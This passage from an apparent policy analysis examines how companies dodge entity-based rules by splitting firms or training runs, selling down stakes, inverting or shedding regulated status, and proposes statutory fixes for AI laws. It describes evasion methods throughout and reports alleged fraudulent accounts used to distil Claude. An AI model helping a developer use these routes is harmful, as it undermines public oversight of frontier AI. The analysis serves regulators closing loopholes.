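Neither Onji nor Hugger compared the same threshold with and without an aggregation rule, so we can't tell from their studies how much such rules reduce splitting. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because the penalties, countries and methods differed. Hugger's results suggest that avoidance continues under a whole-group threshold but comes mainly from groups close to the line. With a $500 million threshold, groups up to 50% above the line have revenue of up to $750 million. That range includes Merrow, at $700 million, but few groups with similar revenue would be likely to shrink enough to escape the threshold.

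The rules in Hugger's study required only confidential reports. *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?* (Suzuki and Kawakubo, 2021) similarly attributes Japanese manufacturers' response to the value-added tax thresholds mainly to compliance costs. Transparency duties like California's could therefore cause some avoidance, even though complying costs a large company little.

### Splitting cash deposits

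US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer who wants to avoid a report can divide $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000. Under an aggregation rule, a bank must add up the transactions it knows one person has made in a day, so it must still report the three deposits if it knows the customer made them all on the same day. The rule does not help if the customer spreads the deposits over a week or uses three banks that are unaware of each other's deposits.

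In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to divide transactions to evade the report, which lawyers call structuring. Courts had previously disagreed about whether customers who did this were breaking any law. The offence applies to the customer even though the bank has the duty to report, and it applies even if the money is legal.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. Prosecutors must still prove that the customer meant to evade the report, but a series of deposits just below $10,000 is often good evidence of that intent.

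An offence based on purpose can cover arrangements that no aggregation rule anticipated, but it also affects people who are hiding nothing. A Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that most of the money in a sample of structuring cases came from legal sources. In 2019 Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize such money.

A similar offence for AI would prohibit dividing a training run to avoid the law. Proving that motive would be difficult, so legislators should first write an aggregation rule for compute and treat the offence as a supplement.

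### Dividing a developer's revenue

Merrow is a poor example for the AI laws because it has already trained a frontier model, so it remains a frontier developer under California law. A better example is a hypothetical group called Halden, which has $900 million in revenue and has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It now plans to train one with 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose Halden first splits its business into three wholly owned subsidiaries with $300 million in revenue each, and one of them, Halden Labs, trains the model. California's SB 53, in the copy held by AGORA, and the bill before the New York State Assembly both count affiliates' revenue, so Halden Labs is a large frontier developer.

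The text is less clear if there is no parent company. Suppose three founders own the companies directly:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Lowest stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder 1 | 40% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Founder 2 | 35% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Founder 3 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 25% |

No founder has a majority of any company, so lawyers could dispute whether the three are "under common control". New York has the better argument, because its definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, and the founders might be a group that controls all three companies. In California the state would have to persuade a court that several people can exercise control together. The 1969 tax rule would settle the matter, since the founders' identical ownership is 75%. A legislature could adapt it without the 80% condition that caused the trouble in *Vogel*:

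> Companies are also under common control if the same five or fewer persons together own more than half of each company. Each person's stake counts only up to the smallest share that person owns in any of the companies.

The regulator would also need to know who the owners are. New York requires large frontier developers that are privately held to list everyone who owns 5% or more, but a company that believes it is below the revenue threshold would not file a list. The state should be able to request one from any frontier developer.

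Two smaller changes would make the revenue test more precise. First, legislators could exclude sales between affiliates. The texts do not specify whether these count, so a group with $450 million in outside sales and $100 million in internal sales might or might not exceed $500 million. Second, legislators could look at revenue from more than one year. The 15% global minimum tax, which uses the same €750 million threshold as the country reports, covers groups that exceeded it in at least two of the previous four years. If California counted revenue "in either of the two preceding calendar years", a developer could not leave the upper tier by delaying sales for a single year.

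### Dividing the training between affiliates

Now suppose Halden has two subsidiaries, Halden Labs and Halden Compute. Halden Labs trains the model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and Halden Compute then continues training it with another 0.9 × 10^26. Splitting the training this way would cost far less than dividing a factory or a sales team, because handing over the model means copying files.

The finished model is probably a frontier model under California's SB 53, because that definition depends on the compute used to train the model, regardless of who used it. But there may be no frontier developer, because SB 53 defines one by the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use. Read literally, this excludes both subsidiaries, since each used only 0.9 × 10^26 operations. The group's $900 million in revenue would not change the result, because the revenue test applies only to a company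 that is already a frontier developer. On this reading, nobody would have to publish anything about the model.

The Attorney General could reasonably argue that the compute count includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so Halden Compute should count the work it took over from Halden Labs. Halden Compute would answer that it did not "use" that compute. The Attorney General could also reasonably argue that the parent company initiated the training and used all 1.8 × 10^26 operations itself. This would be convincing if the parent's engineers planned both stages and the parent paid for the chips, but less so if the parent only owned the shares. Either argument could succeed, but a company planning a training run could not be sure of the outcome.

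New York's text is much stronger, because two subsidiaries carrying out one plan are a natural example of persons "acting in concert". Together they used 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and with their affiliates they had $900 million in revenue.

California could close the gap by applying its affiliate rule to compute:

> A person's computing power includes any computing power that its affiliates use, or intend to use, to train the same model or an earlier version of it. Affiliates may appoint one of themselves to carry out their duties, but each remains liable.

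Both subsidiaries would then count 1.8 × 10^26 operations and be large frontier developers. The rule counts only the training of a single model and its earlier versions, because a rule that added up all of a group's training would cover a company that had trained 20 unrelated small models.

New York may be able to clarify its law without new legislation. The bill lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement it, so the office could explain what "acting in concert" means. *Vogel* does not bind New York's courts on this question, but it shows how a court might limit such a rule. The Supreme Court gave the Treasury little freedom to interpret "controlled group" because Congress had already defined the term in detail, and it suggested that an agency has more freedom when a term is general. "Acting in concert" is general and undefined, so the office probably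 has more freedom to interpret it than the Treasury had in *Vogel*.

### Dividing the training between unrelated firms

Finally, suppose Halden does half of the training and contracts the other half to Osper, an unrelated company with $200 million in revenue. The clause above would not cover them because they are not affiliates. This arrangement is more expensive for Halden, which has to share its most valuable technology, and probably some of the profits, with Osper.

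In California, neither company used more than 10^26 operations, and the state can no longer argue that the parent used all the compute. It could still argue that Osper inherits the compute from the first half of the run, or that the singular "person" includes the plural, but both arguments are uncertain. New York's phrase "acting in concert" probably covers the two companies, but the text does not specify whether the revenue test adds their revenues together. If Halden and Osper had $300 million each, they would exceed $500 million only if it did.

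Both states could settle these questions with a rule on joint training:

> Persons who agree to train a model together are treated as one person. The revenue of every member and its affiliates, and the computing power they use for the model, count as that person's. Supplying chips, data or money is not in itself an agreement to train a model.

The last sentence protects cloud companies and investors. Legislators might also let the members choose one company to publish the documents, as with affiliates, while keeping every member liable.

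The two companies may also have no agreement. Halden could release its half-trained model to the public, and Osper could download it and continue the training. The companies would not be acting in concert, so New York would have the same difficulty as California. Counting all the earlier compute against Osper would cover this case, but then a student who made a tiny change to a very large public model would also count as a frontier developer.

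A state could reasonably adapt the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models, and count the original compute toward a new developer's total only if that developer adds more than a third of that amount. Osper matched the original 0.9 × 10^26 operations, so its total would be 1.8 × 10^26 and it would be a frontier developer, while a student who added 10^22 operations would not. Halden would rightly have no duties if it had really stopped at 0.9 × 10^26 and had no arrangement with Osper, because it would have trained only a model below the threshold.

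## Selling down ownership to escape sanctions and export controls

A revenue test that includes affiliates depends on who controls whom, so a group that can't escape it by splitting into subsidiaries might still escape it by selling part of a subsidiary to outsiders. Sanctions and export controls offer the best-documented examples, because governments list names and then have to decide which unlisted companies to treat as listed.

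### Lists of names

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list. US persons must freeze, or "block", any property they hold that belongs to a listed person, and generally may not do business with that person. This is the simplest kind of entity-based rule, because officials do not have to define a forbidden activity and a bank's software can check a customer's name in seconds.

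OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a company under sanctions for drug trafficking that reincorporated under a different name, with new nominal owners, and continued its business. Listed owners can also transfer a company to a relative, or sell enough shares that the company is no longer legally tied to them. Officials can add each new company to the list, but first they have to find it and collect evidence.

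### The 50 percent rule

OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on the list. Torres notes in *Old Rule, New Risk* (2026) that holdings count together even if the owners are under different sanctions programmes. The table shows how the rule works for two blocked persons, X and Y, when unconnected investors own the remaining shares.

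| Holdings | Blocked persons' share of the last company's profits | Blocked companies |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 30% of A, and Y owns 25% of A | 55% | A |
| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 25% | A and B |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B, and A owns 40% of B | 30% | A and B |
| X owns 49% of A, which owns all of B | 49% | None |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, which each own 50% of C | 25% | None |

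OFAC checks each company in an ownership chain in turn instead of multiplying the percentages. In the second row, A is blocked, so its whole 50% stake in B counts. In the fourth row, A is not blocked, so its stake in B does not count, even though X's share of B's profits is almost twice as large as in the second row. An owner who cuts its stake in a holding company from 50% to 49% can therefore unblock every subsidiary below it.

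OFAC's 50 percent rule depends on ownership, not control. A blocked person who holds 49% of a company's shares does not trigger it, even if that person chooses every director. OFAC can still list a company by name because a blocked person controls it, but it has to do so case by case.

Private businesses do most of the checking. Torres explains that Microsoft paid a settlement to OFAC in 2023 partly because its screening had missed unlisted customers whose majority owners were blocked. An AI law would face a similar problem if a regulator or cloud provider knew a developer's name but not its shareholders.

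### En+ and Rusal

In April 2018 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and several of his companies, including the holding company En+, the power company EuroSibEnergo and Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. Aluminium prices soared, and Rusal's subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland and Jamaica faced closure. The U.S. Treasury Department (2018) told Congress in December that the companies had not been the main target. It wanted Deripaska to reduce his stakes and give up control, so in this case the government was asking for a restructuring.

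The deal cut Deripaska's stake in En+ from about 70% to 44.95% in three steps (En+ Group, 2019). En+ issued new shares, equal to 10.55% of the enlarged company, to a subsidiary of the commodities trader Glencore in return for Glencore's 8.75% of Rusal. That alone would have diluted a 70% stake to about 63% without Deripaska selling any shares. VTB, a Russian state bank, took over En+ shares that Deripaska's companies had pledged as security for debts. Deripaska also donated some shares to a charitable foundation.

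Any stake below 50% would have been low enough to avoid the automatic 50 percent rule. But En+, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo were sanctioned by name, so they could come off the list only if OFAC agreed, and OFAC demanded much more. A holder of 44.95% can often win shareholder votes because many small shareholders do not vote. If owners voted 80% of the shares at a meeting, a 44.95% stake would carry 56% of the votes cast.

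The agreement therefore limited Deripaska's votes to 35%. A trust would vote the rest of his shares the same way as the majority of the other shareholders. Independent trustees would vote the shares held by VTB, the foundation and shareholders with family or professional ties to him. He could nominate at most four of the 12 directors, and the other eight had to be independent of him. His dividends would go into a blocked account, and he could never increase his stake. En+ and Rusal also had to send OFAC monthly compliance certificates and their board minutes. If they broke the terms, OFAC could put them back on the sanctions list.

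K&L Gates' *OFAC Announces Intent to Remove Sanctions* (2019) records that 57 senators voted to stop the delisting, three short of the number needed to proceed. The House voted against the delisting by 362 to 53, but OFAC removed the companies from the list on January 27, 2019.

Critics doubted that the new shareholders were independent. Fortune (2019) wrote that Deripaska and his allies would reportedly keep a controlling share. Lincoln Daily News' *Questions linger over Deripaska's Rusal influence* raised the possibility that allies' votes could lift his share above 50% despite the cap. The 10.55% held by Glencore, a long-standing partner, would bring him only to 45.55%, so he would have needed others' votes too.

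En+'s chairman, Lord Barker, replied that minority shareholders and independent American trustees now controlled nearly two thirds of the shares. His reply was consistent with the critics' account, because Glencore was one of those minority shareholders. They disagreed about how Glencore would behave, and ownership records cannot show who was right about that.

An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2019) suggested that VTB, a bank, could compensate Deripaska for his lost dividends by writing off debts. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* pointed out that his financial gain depended largely on the market value of the shares VTB had taken. BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, thought the sale had done little to loosen the Russian government's ties to the companies. This is a fair criticism of the outcome, though the deal had not required those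 ties to be loosened.

These forecasts date from around the time of the delisting and do not show that Deripaska directed En+ afterwards. The agreement illustrates how much supervision a regulator may need to ensure that an owner who sells down a stake also gives up control. OFAC vetted the directors one by one and reserved the right to examine their replacements. An AI regulator that had to do this for every minority investor in a developer would need far more staff than most regulators have.

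### Sales that happen only on paper

En+ negotiated its restructuring openly, but some owners have only pretended to give up control. In Torres's example, a sanctioned person who owns 60% of a company nominally sells 20% to a relative or a shell company. The remaining 40% is below the threshold, but the seller still decides what the company does and may still collect the profits.

OFAC does not accept that such a transfer ends the blocked person's interest. Its 2026 guidance lists warning signs, none of them decisive alone, such as a price far from market value, a buyer from the seller's family, a sale shortly before or after the sanctions, and a seller who continues to use the property. OFAC also disregards any unauthorised sale made after the listing if the property is in the United States or a US person holds it.

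One of its examples concerns Vladimir Potanin, one of the richest people in Russia, who transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for the benefit of each of his four young children. OFAC concluded that Potanin still had an interest in the foundations and kept their money from passing through American banks. In June 2024 the United States put the company and the foundations on the list.

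OFAC also penalises firms that rely on formal ownership. It fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing an investment for the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov. According to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026), GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked, because no blocked person owned 50% of it. OFAC rejected that opinion because GVA's managers had dealt personally with Kerimov and a nephew who acted for him. IPI Partners, a private equity firm with similar legal advice, settled for about $11.5 million.

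Jenner & Block conclude that the 50 percent rule is now only a minimum. The threshold catches the easy cases without any investigation, and the broader test deals with owners who move just below it. The broader test creates uncertainty, because a business that has correctly added up the shares can still owe a large fine if it ignored signs of a hidden owner. These are the cases that OFAC discovered, so we can't tell from them how many sanctioned Russians really sold their companies after 2022 and how many successfully hid their stakes.

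### New subsidiaries and the Entity List

Until 2025, American export controls had no equivalent of the 50 percent rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that generally need a licence to receive American technology. For many of these companies, the bureau presumes it will refuse the licence. A listed company's subsidiary was a separate legal person and faced the restrictions only if the bureau listed it too.

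Kharon, a research firm that sells tools for tracing ownership, gives two examples. In October 2023 BIS listed the Chinese chip designer Biren and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Biren then formed two more subsidiaries, both registered to design chips, among other purposes. A year and a half later, neither was under any US restriction. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after its own listing, with $63 million in paid-in capital and some of the same leaders.

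Kharon did not find that any of these subsidiaries had bought restricted technology, and a growing company has many reasons to create new subsidiaries. But the parent kept ownership, control and profits, and could have gained a lawful route to American suppliers for the cost of registering a company.

The United States put Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, on the Entity List in May 2019 and later restricted its supply of chips made abroad with American technology. In November 2020 Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, to a company formed by more than 30 dealers and by businesses linked to the city government of Shenzhen. Huawei said it would keep no shares in Honor and have no part in running it.

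Within months, Honor had signed agreements with American suppliers, including the chip designer Qualcomm. In August 2021, 14 Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department to add Honor to the Entity List, arguing that the sale had been a way around the export controls. An ownership test does not account for the engineers and products that moved with the business, so if Huawei really kept no shares, even a strict percentage rule would not cover Honor. But Huawei lost its second phone brand and the income from it, which is a substantial penalty.

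### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company that listed companies owned at least 50% of, directly or indirectly, alone or together (BIS, 2025). The rule also covered companies owned by those on a separate list of military end users, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

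The rule would have closed the route that Kharon described, since a wholly owned subsidiary exceeds the ownership threshold from the day it is formed. It would not have covered Honor after a complete sale, or a subsidiary in which a listed company kept 49% and outsiders held the rest. Exporters would also have had to trace the owners of their foreign customers.

The rule was in effect for six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade agreement between the United States and China. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in many electronics and magnets (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). Shortly before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027. China also announced two-month extensions of several trade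 measures, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). As of early December 2026, the rule is therefore not in effect, and the Entity List's restrictions again do not cover an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company.

BIS expected to receive about 245 fewer licence applications in the first year of the suspension, according to Thomson Reuters (2025). That number is a poor guide to how many companies the rule covered, because several suppliers might each apply to sell to the same subsidiary, while many others would not apply for a licence that BIS was likely to refuse.

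BIS suspended the rule for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. It could do so quickly because it had created the rule by regulation, and the law exempts such changes from the usual requirement to consult the public. A similar rule for AI developers would be harder to bargain away if the legislature wrote it into the statute, as California did with its affiliate clause.

### Controls that follow the chip

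Commerce also controls some products for every buyer in a given country. Advanced AI chips need a licence for any buyer in China, so a new, unlisted Chinese subsidiary still needs one. The controls also cover shipments to companies elsewhere that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Sellers therefore have an incentive to change the product so that it falls outside the controls, as Nvidia did.

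A Chinese company could still rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in a data centre, in Malaysia for example, while only the results crossed a border.

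Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

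Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12 million. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. If each ran at the speed of Merrow's chips, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they could complete just under 10^25 operations in a year. A Chinese developer could still train a fairly large model below the threshold, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

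Splitting the work between data centres does not necessarily avoid the rule, because it adds together centres that are linked by a network and work as one, regardless of who owns the buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that gains a Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule still depends on who the customer is. The same chips doing the same work need no licence under this provision if the customer is a German company with no Chinese parent. Data centres and chip sellers must therefore investigate who owns and controls their customers, much as banks do under sanctions.

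Suppose a Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore rents 3,000 H100s. The rule covers the data centre because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese. If the parent sold 60% of the subsidiary to a Singaporean fund, the subsidiary might no longer have a Chinese ultimate parent. However, the rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company, so the sale should not avoid the rule if the subsidiary still trains the former parent's models. This is hard to detect, because a data centre can measure chip usage more easily than it can tell who will receive the finished model.

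BIS tried to reduce this dependence on ownership by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. An exporter always knows the country of delivery, even if it doesn't know the real owner. But the rule exempts companies that have American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided they meet reporting requirements, so ownership still matters for companies that want the exemption.

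### The TikTok law

Congress took another approach to TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A law of April 2024 named both the app and the company, and banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance divested it. Because the law named ByteDance, lawyers could not dispute whether it covered the company, though they could still dispute what kind of sale would be enough.

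The law treats a company that owns an app as controlled by a foreign adversary if persons based in an adversary country own at least 20% of the company, directly or indirectly. Beyond this ownership test, the president must determine that the sale ends foreign adversary control and rules out any continuing operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

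The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. In September 2025 Trump approved a plan for a new American joint venture, and the deal closed in January 2026. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the law's 20% limit.

Holding just less than the limit Congress set is not improper, and the law was meant to reduce ByteDance's stake. The algorithm is harder to judge because the joint venture is responsible for retraining it on American users' data but reportedly uses it under a licence from ByteDance. People can disagree about whether a licence counts as continuing cooperation, and the law leaves that judgement to the president, who had also negotiated the deal. An ownership limit is easy to check but also easy to satisfy. The rule on operational ties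 addresses the real concern, but only if the official who applies it is willing to reject a deal.

### Ownership tests in AI companies' own policies

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and other unsupported regions to companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. The ban expressly covers any company more than 50% owned by businesses from those regions. Unlike OFAC's rule, which applies from 50%, this ownership test doesn't cover a joint venture exactly half owned by Chinese businesses, though Anthropic could still refuse it on grounds of control.

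Other developers have set different limits. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were lawful. The list restricts defence purchasing and does not prohibit sales to the companies' subsidiaries. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections.

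Under Anthropic's test, a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore is an easy case once Anthropic knows who owns it, and Anthropic has reportedly acted against Chinese developers that used such subsidiaries to distil its models. But customers can lie about who they are. In a letter to a Senate committee in June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account on average, which might not look unusual for a busy business customer. If the accusation is right, Alibaba evaded the test, and a lower ownership threshold would not have stopped it. Identity checks and software that detects many accounts acting together would have been more useful.

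The Atlantic Council recommends requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, and tracking the directors and controlling owners of restricted companies as they move to new ones. Both measures would help expose restricted owners who operate through people or companies that aren't on a restricted list. Tracking individuals is more intrusive, and people who have really left a restricted company would need a way to clear themselves.

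### What selling down would do to an AI law

Halden, the hypothetical group with $900 million in revenue, illustrates the effect on AI laws. Suppose its wholly owned subsidiary, Halden Labs, earns only $50 million of that revenue and trains a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Halden then sells 20% of the subsidiary to each of three unconnected investment funds and keeps 40%.

If a law listed Halden by name and had no look-through rule, Halden Labs would not be covered even before the sale. Under a rule like OFAC's, Halden Labs would be covered only until the sale. Halden itself would stay on the list either way. A law that also listed Halden Labs by name would cover it until officials agreed to remove it, so they could set conditions for removal, as OFAC did for En+.

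Under California's SB 53, Halden Labs remains a frontier developer after the sale, but its tier depends on whether Halden's remaining 40% stake still amounts to "control", a term the law doesn't define. Halden Labs stays in the upper tier if it does, and otherwise drops to the lower tier because only its own $50 million in revenue counts.

If a company with $2 billion in revenue bought the 60%, Halden Labs would become its affiliate and stay in the upper tier. Halden therefore has to find several buyers, none of which controls the subsidiary, or one buyer with little revenue of its own.

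Such a sale could be much cheaper for Halden than it sounds. If Halden Labs is worth $5 billion, the funds would pay Halden $3 billion for their shares. That would be a fair price for the future profits Halden loses, so its main loss would be control. AI developers often sell shares to pay for chips anyway, so it would be hard to prove that Halden sold to avoid the law. By contrast, OFAC's conditions barred Deripaska from receiving cash for the shares he gave up in En+.

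Legislators could make the revenue test harder to escape without banning any sale. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer's affiliates are those it has now or those it had when they earned the revenue. A short amendment could settle this and delay the benefit of a sale:

> A developer's affiliates include any person that was its affiliate at any time in the preceding calendar year.

If Halden sold the shares in June 2027, its revenue would count until the end of 2028. The state could use that time to check whether Halden was still directing the subsidiary's work.

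Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would be less sensitive to the sale. It has no affiliate clause, so it would cover Halden Labs under any owner if the company's own research spending was high enough.

Selling shares does not affect a trigger based only on training compute or capability. In the EU, the duties would likewise stay with the model's provider, whoever owned its shares.

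## Moving headquarters or giving up a regulated legal status

A company can also change its nationality while keeping the same owners, or give up the legal status that made it subject to a rule. American companies have changed nationality for decades to save tax, and banks have given up a regulated legal status to avoid capital requirements. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, but China still considered it a Chinese company.

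### How a corporate inversion works

In a corporate inversion, a US company comes under a new foreign parent while its offices, factories and managers mostly stay where they are. In the simplest version, the company set up a subsidiary in, say, Bermuda, and its shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the subsidiary. The Bermuda company then owned the American one, and the original shareholders still owned the whole group.

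The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) explains why this saved tax. A group's tax residence depended on where its parent was incorporated. The United States taxed a group with an American parent on its worldwide profits, though usually only once it brought the foreign profits back to the United States. It generally taxed a group with a foreign parent only on its American profits. If a group with an American parent earned $100 million abroad, paid 15% tax there and brought the money home, it owed the US rate of 35% minus a credit for the foreign tax, or another $20 million. After an inversion, it owed the United States nothing on those profits. The new parent could also lend money to the American company, which could then deduct the interest from its taxable profits.

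The Congressional Budget Office studied companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 and were profitable both before and after. In the year after they inverted, their worldwide tax expense fell by $45 million on average, and from 29% of earnings to 18%.

### The 60 and 80 percent tests

Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, which compares the owners before and after the deal. The table shows the result when a US company worth $8 billion combines with a foreign company under a new foreign parent, and both companies' owners are paid entirely in the parent's shares.

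| Value of the foreign company | Stake of the former US shareholders | Tax treatment of the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 88.9% | American, because the stake is 80% or more |
| $3 billion | 72.7% | Foreign, but with some of the tax benefits removed |
| $6 billion | 57.1% | Foreign, with no penalty, because the stake is below 60% |

A merger with the company's own Bermuda subsidiary leaves the old shareholders with 100% of the new parent, so it no longer makes the company foreign for US tax purposes. The law exempts groups with substantial business in the new parent's country. Treasury at one point set the minimum at 10% of the group's activity, and in 2012 raised it to 25% of the group's employees, tangible assets and income.

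### How companies responded to each tightening

Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, a report for Congress, write that the 2004 law largely ended moves to tax havens where the group did no real business. Some companies then used the business exception, until the 2012 regulations effectively closed it. Others merged with real foreign companies. According to the St. Louis Fed's *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out*, Burger King combined with the Canadian restaurant chain Tim Hortons, and the medical technology firm Medtronic bought Ireland's Covidien. The companies that announced inversions in 2014 had combined assets of $319 billion, more than all those that had inverted in the previous 30 years.

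In September 2014 the Treasury restricted some of the methods companies used to stay below 80%, and made it harder for inverted groups to use their untaxed foreign profits. The drug maker AbbVie and the banana company Chiquita dropped their plans, although Chiquita's shareholders had also voted against its merger. Burger King went ahead with its plan. Many of the later deals aimed for less than 60%, where the law imposed no penalty.

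The largest was a merger worth about $160 billion, which the American drug maker Pfizer agreed with Allergan in November 2015. Allergan was Irish for tax purposes, and Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56% of the combined company. But much of Allergan's size came from recently buying American companies, partly with its own shares. On April 4, 2016, the Treasury announced that it would ignore shares that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. Ignoring seven of the 44 percentage points that belonged to Allergan's shareholders would have raised the Pfizer shareholders' stake above 60% (56 out of 93), and ignoring 30 would have raised it to 80% (56 out of 70). Pfizer abandoned the merger two days after the announcement.

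A federal court in Texas struck down that rule in 2017 because the Treasury had not consulted the public first, and the Treasury reissued it in 2018. The deal had been abandoned long before then. A regulator that acts quickly can therefore stop a restructuring even with a rule that later fails in court, though this is not a good way to make law.

Reuters' *Tax inversion deals saved U.S. companies $45 million on average* (2017) dates the last wave of inversions to 2011–2014. Marples and Gravelle also cite figures showing that acquisitions of US businesses from Ireland, a favourite destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. A few huge mergers can dominate such totals, but the regulations probably explain much of the drop. The cut in the corporate tax rate to 21% cannot explain it, because Congress passed that cut after the drop.

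An American company could once invert, or move its legal home abroad, by doing little more than registering there. In 2004 Congress made inversions much more expensive without banning them, and a company now usually has to merge with a foreign company at least a quarter its size.

### Barclays and Deutsche Bank

The Federal Reserve supervises US bank holding companies, which are companies that control a bank. From 2001 it exempted the US holding companies of sound foreign banks from American capital requirements, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders rather than lenders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, ended that exemption in July 2015.

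Barclays, a British bank, had a US holding company that owned both a small credit card bank and a large securities business. In November 2010 Barclays moved the card bank to another part of the group. The holding company no longer controlled a bank, so it was no longer a bank holding company. Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, did much the same in February 2012 with its American subsidiary Taunus, which had more than $350 billion in assets and only about $5 billion in equity. Both banks' securities businesses carried on as before. According to press estimates, Barclays would otherwise have needed roughly $12 billion in extra capital in the United States, and Deutsche Bank as much as $20 billion. The banks would still have owned that money, but could not have used it elsewhere.

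In February 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that applied regardless of bank holding company status. It covered foreign banks with at least $50 billion in assets worldwide and $50 billion in the United States outside their branches. By July 2016 each had to place almost all of its US subsidiaries under one "intermediate holding company", whether or not any of them was a bank. That company had to meet much the same capital requirements as an American bank holding company. Barclays and Deutsche Bank had to form one, so their reorganisations had postponed the main requirements by only about a year.

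The new trigger was still entity-based, but it depended on the size of the American business instead of a legal category, so moving one small bank no longer made a difference. A foreign bank could still reduce the total that counted by moving business into its US branches or out of the country, which meant changing where it booked its loans and trades.

### GE Capital

In July 2013 GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, became one of the four companies that the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated for stricter supervision. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. GE Capital shrank from about $540 billion in assets at the end of 2012 to about $265 billion in early 2016, and greatly reduced the short-term borrowing that had made it vulnerable in 2008. The council withdrew the designation in June 2016.

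General Electric, like Barclays, wanted to lose its regulated status, but it changed its business to do so. Barclays' American securities dealer owed the same debts the day after the reorganisation as the day before. GE Capital had become a much smaller company that borrowed more safely, which was what the designation was meant to encourage. Many of its loans went to new owners, including Wells Fargo, a bank the Federal Reserve already supervised, and Blackstone, an investment firm it did not. Some of the risk therefore left the supervised part of the financial system. But the council was concerned that one company's failure could damage all the others. Dividing the loans among several owners reduced that danger, so the outcome looks much more like the rule working than like avoidance.

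An AI developer would find the same sale harder to defend. Half of a loan portfolio can do about half the damage of the whole, but a model is just as capable after a sale, and if the seller keeps a copy, there are two companies to watch. A developer that left a regulated category by selling its models would reduce the risk only if the buyers were at least as careful.

### A status that is hard to give up

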